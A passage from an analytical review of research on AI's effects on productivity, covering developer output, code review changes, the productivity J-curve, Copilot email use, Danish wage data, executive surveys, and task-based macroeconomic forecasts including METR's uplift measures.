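How much developers used AI, measured in AI-written lines, predicted their output better than how many months they had been using it. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing.

Learning by use could produce this pattern, but so could reverse causation, since developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written lines. Developers who used AI more in the past also tend to use it more now, and their current use may explain the pattern. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers who completed about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Skill changes little from one week to the next, so this difference must come from something else, such as how much engineers used AI that week or what they were working on.

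Other workplace studies show little sign of learning. Gains did not clearly grow after the first two or three months among the customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond or among developers using Copilot. In the METR trial, practice did not clearly reduce the slowdown. A better test of learning would give new and experienced users the same tasks and model, and measure how well both groups work without AI.

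Gains may also grow as models improve. During the study, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which developers could use in their coding tools. Developers who used AI did not clearly gain more than non-users after any of these releases. The comparison is weak, because only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use after the last release. It would also miss any benefit that reached both users and non-users, for example through automated code review. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of Claude Code grew after a better model came out.

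### How large the company's gain was

AI was not assigned at random, and early adopters already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues, so the researchers compared developers with their own past. Before adopters started using AI, their output followed a similar trend to that of non-users, which supports the comparison. It would still mislead if developers changed how they worked in the same month they started using AI, perhaps because they had become keener to meet the target.

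By early 2026, hardly anyone was left to show what would have happened without AI. Even the comparison group was not entirely free of it. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI. The estimated effect of adoption, averaged over all months of use, therefore depends heavily on the method:

| How the calculation allows for company-wide changes | Average increase in pull requests |
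|---|---|
| One adjustment for all months after the order | 42% |
| A separate adjustment for each month | 22% |
| Comparison only with developers not yet using AI, first method | 18%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Comparison only with developers not yet using AI, second method | 14%, not quite distinguishable from zero |

He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The lower figure assumes that AI caused none of the increase that everyone shared, and the upper figure assumes that it caused all of it, through better models, automated review or tools missing from the records. But the methods in the last two rows of the table suggest that the effect could be smaller than 1.5. The researchers reply that these methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the date rather than to AI, and so understate an effect that grows with use,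 but the data are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into more pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests they did not. Bug fixes and new features increased more than routine maintenance did. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show how valuable the extra code was, and the researchers had no data on releases or on customers' use of the software.

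Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. The estimate for older projects was only 12%, which is not distinguishable from zero. This difference fits the slowdown that METR found among developers working on large, mature projects. However, the company's newer projects also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the reason.

### A different way of reviewing code

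The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, partly because more developers were active, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by changing who did the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |
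| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment, both before and after the surge. Review also slowed in 2025, when the time from first commit to merging rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. That figure later fell, mostly because more changes skipped careful human review. Among those that still received it, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

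The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against costs that build up slowly. Teams reverse changes that cause obvious problems, but they may keep working code that is hard to understand. The Cursor study found this kind of cost, but He and colleagues did not measure complexity.

The extra output also cost money. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for every pull request. These figures exclude spending on other AI tools and the cost of engineers' time.

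### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding a review process takes work that produces nothing to sell at first. Across an economy, such work can make a useful technology look unproductive for years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this happens with general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which have uses in most industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Electricity took about a generation to make factories more productive, because owners had to rethink their layout.

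Economists usually calculate productivity growth as whatever growth in output remains after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in labour) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Productivity growth is usually calculated as output growth minus the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. Firms that adopt a new technology also invest in training and new procedures, which the accounts mostly leave out. While firms are building these assets, the formula counts the labour used but not the assets it creates, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the assets help produce ordinary goods but are not counted as capital, so measured productivity growth is too high.

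Suppose a firm's 100 workers each make one unit a year. The firm adopts AI, and ten of them spend a year redesigning jobs and training their colleagues. Counted output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though those ten workers have created something of lasting value. If they then return to production and the 100 workers together make 115 units a year, measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point. A graph of measured productivity over time would look like a letter J, dipping and then climbing above its starting level.

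Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from stock market values. If a firm's value rises by more than its recorded investment, they treat the difference as hidden investment. In the published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they estimate that counting the hidden assets that accompany computers and software raises the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. The method assumes that share prices correctly reflect what firms own. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, the method will overstate hidden investment.

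The J-curve is only one explanation for weak productivity growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention Robert Gordon's view that recent technologies are less powerful than enthusiasts believe. If Gordon is right, the dip may never turn into a gain.

### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues looked for a J-curve in US manufacturing, using large Census Bureau surveys. The AI they studied predates the spread of generative AI and includes machine vision, self-guided vehicles and software that learns to predict when equipment will need maintenance. About 23% of plants used some form of it in 2021.

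That year, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive, after adjustments for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology. A separate analysis compared each of about 55,000 firms with itself in 2012 and 2017, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2%.

The study also reports a much larger productivity loss of 44%, based on comparing plants by whether their managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation, and the published estimates imply that they were about 5% less productive. The 44% figure assumes that AI caused that whole difference and scales it up to a full standard deviation of AI use. If part of the difference had another cause, the scaling would magnify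 the resulting error about twelvefold. Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard it as typical.

The evidence for a later rise is weaker. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, by about 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in labour productivity (output per worker). That productivity gain is less than a fifth of the earlier 2% fall. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the average firm had not made up its loss by 2021. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* calls the decline temporary, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

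Even this modest growth may be overstated, because the analysis covers only firms that survived until 2021. McElheran and colleagues warn that this probably biases their long-term estimates. They also did not know when each firm adopted AI, so they could not date the low point or say how long recovery took.

The losses seem to be more than an accounting error. Factories that used more AI had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people in the short run. The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, many of which dropped management practices that had worked well, such as having production workers review performance figures. The researchers estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the productivity loss at the older plants. Money spent on training may bring a return later, but a plant that abandons a good practice has to rebuild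 it or find something better.

Generative AI does not always cause a visible dip. The customer-support agents gained in their first month, and output at the software company rose as soon as developers started using AI. A chat assistant or code editor needs no new machinery, so individual workers can benefit before their employer reorganizes anything. The employer's accounts may still show a dip if it pays for tools, training and extra review before it has more to sell.

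### Telling a delay from a failure

During the dip, a firm that is investing successfully can have the same productivity as one that has bought a tool it will never use well. To help tell the two apart, firms could log the hours staff spend on training, redesigning procedures and running old and new systems side by side. If this temporary work causes the dip, output should recover as the hours fall, and the J-curve becomes a less convincing explanation if it doesn't.

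Researchers also need to follow every firm that adopts AI, including those that give it up or close. Suppose productivity at ten firms falls from 100 to 95. Five later reach 104, while the other five stay at 95 and eventually close. Just before the closures, the average across all ten is 99.5, still below the starting level. A study of only the survivors would show average productivity falling to 95 and then rising to 104, an apparent J-curve.

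A firm that loses 5% of its output for a year and then produces 2% more than it originally did needs another two and a half years to make up the loss. Supporters of the J-curve can explain away any disappointing result by saying the gain is still to come, unless they state in advance when they expect it and how large it should be.

The strongest evidence would come from companies that introduced AI to teams in random order, with at least a year between the first and last teams, and counted finished output and all costs. Until the later teams got AI, their results would show what happened without it. After that, their results would show whether a new team with the latest model did as well as a team with a year of practice. Keeping the later teams waiting is difficult, as Microsoft found in its Copilot trial.

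## Where the saved time goes: tasks, pay and profits

Even a lasting gain in speed may not change an employee's pay or a company's profits. That depends on what people do with the time they save. Economists often measure productivity as output per hour worked, and one saved hour can affect that figure in several ways:

| What happens to the saved hour | Recorded hours | Measured output per hour |
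|---|---|---|
| The worker makes more of a product that customers buy | Same | Rises |
| The worker does the same job better | Same | Rises only if the figures capture quality |
| The worker moves to other tasks | Same | Depends on what those tasks produce |
| The worker checks and repairs AI output | Same | Same, because the hour was never free |
| The worker takes longer breaks | Same | Same |
| The worker goes home early and the employer records it | Fall | Rises |

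Many employers record the hours in a contract rather than the hours people work. An employee who leaves at four instead of five gains an hour of leisure that doesn't appear in the statistics. Better work can also be missing from them, especially where nobody sells the result. A teacher who uses a saved hour to prepare a better lesson still teaches the same pupils for the same salary.

### Less email, but as many meetings

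*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises and drafts emails in Outlook, takes notes on video meetings in Teams and drafts text in Word. It is a different product from the GitHub Copilot that programmers use. Firms agreed to keep the two groups separate for six months. The researchers used Microsoft's records of activity in these programs but could not see the content of anyone's work.

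The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors, and the last row covers only regular users of Word.

| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of assignment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −1.7 to −0.9 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
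| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 |

People with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as people without it, in less time. Nearly a quarter of the time saved, about 18 minutes a week, was outside working hours, and people may have spent it on leisure.

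Assignment to Copilot raised the share of people who used it in at least half of the weeks by about 36 percentage points. Dividing 1.3 hours by 0.36 gives the study's estimate that these regular users saved 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. This estimate is too high if people who used Copilot less often also saved time.

The way Microsoft's records measure email may also exaggerate the time saved. An email session continues until the user has gone 15 minutes without opening a message, so someone who opens one every ten minutes all morning appears to spend the whole morning on email. People with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, which could have reduced their measured time by more than they actually saved.

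People used Copilot most in Teams, yet they spent no less time in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the experiment, suggests that AI may make meetings more useful, so teams move more work, such as brainstorming, into them. Dillon and colleagues prefer the explanation that employees can change how they handle their own inboxes but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten or cancel a meeting. In support of this, time in recurring meetings did not change, but people with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without asking anyone.

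If coordination is the obstacle, meetings should change more in teams where many people have Copilot. The researchers found no such difference, but this was a weak test. Firms could buy only 300 licences each at the time, and even in the better-supplied half of the sample, an average of only 37% of a person's close colleagues had the tool.

How much people used Copilot depended heavily on their employer. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Their employer explained 26% of the variation in individual use, while their earlier work habits explained 12%.

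The experiment did not measure what people produced in their extra time without email. They completed collaborative documents faster but did not clearly complete more documents overall. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

### What Danish workers did with the time

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers where their saved time went. They surveyed people in 11 Danish occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited responded in late 2024, from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of monthly pay, hours and occupation. An earlier version circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

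Users saved an average of about 3% of working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The average was 6.1% for marketing professionals, 5.6% for software developers and 0.7% for teachers. About 64% of respondents had used a chatbot at work, so the average across all respondents was about 2% if non-users saved nothing.

These percentages are rough because people reported how often they used chatbots and chose a range for the time they saved on a day of use. The researchers counted "15 to 60 minutes", for example, as 37.5 minutes. Saving that much every workday amounts to 7.8% of working time, assuming eight-hour days, and saving it once a week amounts to 1.6%.

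Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, 29% did more of the same task, 7% took more breaks and 6% had more leisure. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could give several answers. They are shares of users, not of the time saved, and they don't measure how valuable the other tasks were.

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots if their employer encouraged their use, supplied one or offered training, compared with 8% of users whose employer did none of these. Just over a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure that AI use followed the rules. About a quarter involved fitting AI into how a workplace operates, such as writing a policy on its use. Most of the rest involved using AI to produce ideas, drafts or analyses.

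AI also made work for people who did not use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. An average of users' time savings leaves out this extra work.

### Pay and hours

Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4% if not. But the official records show that the users already earned more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much pay had *changed* since then for users and for similar non-users.

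The estimates for pay and recorded hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. There was no clear gain for daily chatbot users or for people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use. None of the 11 occupations showed a clear gain either, although those estimates are less precise.

Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before chatbots arrived, and the 2% limit depends on subtracting this trend. The researchers estimated the trend partly from data after the launch, so subtracting it could also remove part of any gradual effect of AI. Without the adjustment, month-by-month estimates rule out effects larger than 3%.

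These limits matter because the average time saving was only 3%. If employers had passed the full saving on to users as a 3% pay rise, the adjusted estimates would probably have shown it, but a 1% rise would have been too small to detect.

The comparison would also miss any change that affected users and non-users equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think such changes were small. Over 99% of non-users said AI had not affected their pay, and the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed around 20%.

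Chatbot users did change occupation more often. By December 2024, chatbot use was associated with extra work in people's newest occupation equal to about 4% of a full-time job, as if four more people in every hundred had moved into a new occupation full time. The association was strongest in IT support. This may be because chatbots help people enter unfamiliar jobs, or because people who have just changed jobs find them especially useful.

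Earnings grew 12 percentage points more for users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes. That figure does not measure the benefit of AI, because the comparison group had mostly stayed in their occupations, and people often change jobs for better pay. Comparing these users with non-users who also changed occupation would be more informative. Too few users changed occupation to raise average pay among all users.

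The data on all of these outcomes end in December 2024, so the study covers two years of chatbots but not the coding agents that spread among programmers in 2025.

### Why flat pay does not prove flat productivity

Suppose an employee makes 100 items a year. The employer sells them for €1 each, pays the employee €60 and has no other costs. With AI, the employee makes 103 items in the same time. Output per hour rises by 3%, but the accounts depend on who receives the gain:

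| Who receives the gain | Employee's pay | Employer's profit | Sales revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (before AI) | €60 | €40 | €100 |
| The employee, through higher pay | €63 | €40 | €103 |
| The employer | €60 | €43 | €103 |
| Customers, through a price of about €0.97 | €60 | €40 | €100 |
| The company that sells the AI | €60 | €40 | €103 |

Pay and profit each stay flat in three of the four cases with AI. If competition forces the employer to cut prices, even sales revenue stays flat, although productivity has risen.

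Employers have little reason to pay more for a gain that any replacement could achieve with the same chatbot. Rules that fix pay could also delay raises, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay even in occupations where people negotiate individually. Some employees may accept the same pay because AI makes their work easier or more interesting.

Productivity may also have stayed flat. Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the developers in the METR trial did, or spend it on tasks of little value. Employers may still be paying for training and new procedures, as in the early part of a J-curve. The Danish study cannot distinguish between these possibilities because its company revenue records end in 2022. Linking later accounts to the survey would help, although revenue also depends on prices.

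The study provides evidence that employers were not yet using the saved time to cut staff. Total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. The share of workers aged 22 to 25 also changed no differently. Employment in this age group fell in several of the 11 occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the fall.

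### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected the number of employees.

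The average reported gain in sales per employee was 0.29% over the three years. To calculate it, the researchers counted an effect below 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. The result is a poor measure of gains too small for an executive to notice. If half of a firm's staff save 3% of their time and use it productively, the firm gains 1.5%, which could easily go unnoticed in a good or bad year for sales. If AI had raised productivity by an unnoticed 1% at each of the firms that reported no effect, the true average would be about 1.2%, four times the published figure.

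Yotzov and colleagues have good reasons to trust the executives' knowledge of their own firms. The surveys are unpaid, and central banks run three of the four. In the United States and Britain, sales and employment growth in the surveys rose and fell with the official figures over about a decade. However, the researchers first rescaled the survey data to have the same average and spread as the official data, so the comparison shows that the timing agreed but not whether the levels did. Executives also cannot look up what their sales would have been without AI, as they can with actual sales.

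*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable figure, with 37% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026 saying AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also called AI's value significant. Among respondents who used AI at work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity.

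The 37% is a share of the 1,719 people who responded, although it is often described as a share of companies. They came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and most were executives or senior managers. Nobody checked their answers against company accounts. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

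The two surveys' results differ partly because they asked different questions. For example, AI can raise profit by cutting the cost of supplies without changing sales per employee. McKinsey's respondents may also come from organisations unusually interested in AI, since nearly nine in ten said their organisation used it regularly, compared with 69% of firms in the four-country survey.

The gap between 80% and 37% also does not prove that individual gains disappear inside companies. A person who saves ten minutes a week can truthfully report an improvement, but that saving will not visibly change a company's profit. The gains from AI also have to cover its cost before they add to profit, and about one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

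Many managers believe that the gains are getting lost. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quotes the workplace consultant Brian Elliott, who says almost every company has seen individuals report gains without results for the organisation. She also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins were flat at large US companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. This is evidence against a large, general rise in profits, but it cannot isolate the effect of AI, because wages, interest rates and demand also affect both measures.

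Some researchers blame the way companies introduce AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma describes a study of millions of employee reviews that found higher productivity at firms whose employees wrote more favourably about AI. Ma argues that layoffs make employees hostile to AI and so reduce its benefits. Low productivity could also cause the hostility, since an unproductive firm is more likely to lay people off and receive angry reviews. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the most successful users of AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The successful group had only 92 people, and success with AI may have encouraged their organisations to redesign more.

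### Expectations for the next few years

The executives in the four-country survey expected much more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise sales per employee by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. US executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. US employees who answered the same questions expected productivity to rise by 0.9% and employment to rise by 0.5%.

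The executives' past forecasts were informative but too extreme. In one of the surveys, firms whose forecasts of sales growth were ten percentage points higher than other firms' grew about five points faster. Those forecasts covered ordinary sales over one year, and the effect of a new technology over three years is harder to predict.

McKinsey's respondents have already overestimated how often AI would reduce workforces. In 2025, 32% expected it to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting a reduction over the next year still rose to 39% in the 2026 survey.

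## From task speedups to forecasts of economic output

Executives forecast AI's effect on their own firms mostly by judgement. Economists usually scale up results from single tasks to the whole economy. Published forecasts of this kind range from less than 1% to about 20% extra productivity over ten years. They use very similar formulas, so most of the disagreement comes from the numbers put into them.

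### Hulten's theorem

Most of these forecasts rest on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the percentage gain multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For example, if tasks worth 11% of all wages become 10% more productive, output rises by about 1.1%.

The rule is exact only for small changes. A task that becomes five times faster can be treated as going through many small improvements, each of which counts in proportion to the task's share at that point. If the share stays at 11% throughout, the steps add up to a logarithm:

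gain in output, in logs = 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177

METR uses this sum to summarise a forecast by Anthropic and gives the result as around 17%. Strictly, a log gain of 0.177 is a rise of 19%, because e^0.177 is 1.19.

The share stays at 11% only if people do five times as much of the work once they are faster at it. If they did the same amount as before, the work would take 2.2% of their original time instead of 11%, and output would rise by only about 10%. In terms of the bottleneck model for software, using the logarithm means assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. With the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the gain would be about 11%.

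### A forecast from chat logs

The forecast that METR summarised comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. They sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the average time saving was 80%, which means working five times as fast.

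Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used Claude to estimate how workers divide their time among those tasks, and weighted each occupation by its share of US wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They estimated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years, roughly doubling the recent growth rate. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain.

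This estimate assumes that everyone in the United States adopts AI for all the observed tasks within ten years, and that the models never improve. Tamkin and McCrory therefore call it an exercise rather than a prediction. The estimate also leaves out the time people spend checking and finishing the work after they close the chat.

The 80% figure is the weakest part because nobody timed the work. The researchers did test Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, and found a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, nearly as good as the 0.50 for developers' own estimates. But a rank correlation measures only how well Claude orders tasks by length. It would be the same if every estimate were doubled, and Claude did tend to overestimate.

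Claude also fails at some tasks. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the calculation with a larger sample and multiplied the saving on each task by Claude's success rate. The forecast fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for the chatbot, and to 1.0 for companies that build Claude into their own software. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. The adjustment may also be too small, because it counts a failed attempt as saving no time, even though the user lost the time spent on it.

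### A forecast sixteen times smaller

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) also uses a version of Hulten's theorem, but forecasts a gain of only about 0.7% over ten years in total factor productivity, which leaves out growth from added labour and capital. On the same measure, Tamkin and McCrory forecast 1.1% a year, or about 11% over the decade.

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, and within ten years it would be worth using on 23% of those. It saves 27% of the labour cost of each task, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost:

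0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

The two forecasts differ at every step:

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4.6% (19.9% × 23%) | 11%, by METR's summary | 2.4 times |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 80% | 3.0 times |
| How the saving enters the formula | As it stands | As a logarithm, which turns 0.80 into 1.61 | 2.0 times |
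| Labour's share | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.1 times |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | About 11% | 16 times |

The difference in the share of work comes entirely from assumptions about adoption. Acemoglu starts with a larger share of tasks than Tamkin and McCrory do, but assumes that only 23% of them will be worth handing to AI within the decade. Without that assumption, Acemoglu's forecast would be 3.1%.

Acemoglu's 27% saving comes from two early studies, Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. It is halfway between the writers' 40% saving in time and the support agents' 14% gain in speed, although time saved and speed gained are different quantities. Even so, 27% is close to the 21% saving in Google's trial, and much closer than 80% is to what any workplace trial has found. The adoption figure is harder to defend now that chatbots have spread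 so quickly, though a worker who sometimes consults a chatbot has not handed the task over to it.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the broader objection that the formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out faster research, which may be AI's most important effect. It argues that if more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of computing power, that alone could double productivity growth. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge the same omission in their own forecast. Experiments on office tasks can't settle whether AI will speed up research, because they don't measure the rate of new discoveries.

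Some evidence suggests that firms already benefit in ways a cost-saving formula would miss. In a survey of US executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. Measured gains were also smaller than the gains executives perceived.

### Three measures of uplift

Any forecast built from tasks has to specify *which* tasks, because people change what they do when AI makes some work cheaper. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift. They can give very different answers for the same person using the same tool:

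- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they would have chosen before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they choose now would have taken them without AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth once they have rearranged their time.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day instead of four of each.

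With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value depends on how the engineer benefits from each product. METR supposes that value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests. Value then rises 41%, from √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI to √(4 × 8) = 5.66 with it.

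The gaps between the measures grow quickly as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The last column below applies the same definitions to the figures in METR's summary of Tamkin and McCrory's forecast, with people still spending 11% of their time on the faster tasks:

| Measure of uplift | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast | 11% of work five times as fast |
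|---|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | +33% | +67% | +10% |
| In value | +41% | +124% | +19% |
| On new tasks | +50% | +200% | +44% |

The first example shows why the order is the same in every column. With AI, the engineer could produce a third more of everything in eight hours, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests. Anyone who chooses a different mix must find it at least as valuable, so the uplift in value is at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of today's mix in eight hours but chose four of each. The old day's output was therefore worth at least two-thirds of the new day's, so the uplift in value is at most 50%.

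Economists have long used the same reasoning for the cost of living. A price index based on what people used to buy misses the benefit of switching to whatever has become cheaper, while one based on what they buy now exaggerates it. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the true gain lies between the two measures if doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles the total value. They also show that the logarithm in Hulten's theorem already allows for some switching, because it assumes that people do 1% more of a task when its cost falls by 1%.

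### When the ordering fails

The argument assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose the most valuable mix. But the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Suppose the engineer in the example makes the same mistake. AI raises the time for a pull request from 60 minutes to 72, but the engineer thinks it has fallen and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. The engineer now produces two documents and five pull requests a day. The change in speed is −9% on the old tasks and −13% on the new ones. By METR's formula, value falls by 21%, a larger drop because the engineer has also moved to a worse mix of work. A trial that timed only the old tasks would capture less than half of that loss.

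METR mentions other problems. People may spend time with AI now to learn what it can do later, so the tasks they choose this month may not be the most valuable ones at the time. Employees may also prefer pleasant work to work that is useful to their employer. There is no standard way to divide a job into tasks, so two researchers can get different answers from the same working day.

### Why chat logs can overstate value

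Chat logs include new tasks, and only tasks that people chose to use AI for. Tamkin and McCrory seem to avoid this problem by weighting their speedups with O*NET's list of tasks, which describes jobs as they were before AI. If so, their forecast should be too low, like any measure based on old tasks. METR thinks it is more likely to be too high, because each O*NET task is a broad group of tasks, and people can shift their time among them.

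"Translating written material" could be one such group. Imagine a translator who used to spend ten hours a week on contracts, which AI does not speed up. The translator now spends nine hours on contracts and one hour translating office emails with AI. The emails would have taken five hours by hand, so nobody used to translate them. A forecaster who applied the fivefold speedup in the chat log to the whole group would conclude that ten hours now produce 50 hours' worth of work.

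The real gain is far smaller. The translator gave up an hour of contract work to do the emails, so they must be worth at least that much. They must also be worth less than five hours of contract work, or the translator would have done them by hand. If an hour of contract work is always worth the same, ten hours now produce as much value as 10 to 14 hours of contract work.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code when a new model could produce a working app from a single request. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but none was worth months of work. They suggest that such tasks may help explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while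 national output grows only modestly.

### What technical workers report

METR compared speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast. METR also asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent an employer would need to hire if none of them had AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The theory predicts a higher figure for speed than for value if people answer the speed question by thinking of their new tasks.

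The value figures may still be too high. Respondents recalled that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, about when the experienced developers in METR's first trial were taking 19% longer with AI. The two groups differ, and value is not the same as time, but survey respondents can misjudge the benefit of AI just as those developers did. METR examined seven respondents who answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

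Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may be keener on AI than their colleagues. METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Because they knew about the earlier trial, they may have been more realistic, or they may have overcorrected.

### What their transcripts show

In a separate study, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. To measure the time staff actually spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. Dividing the first figure by the second gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

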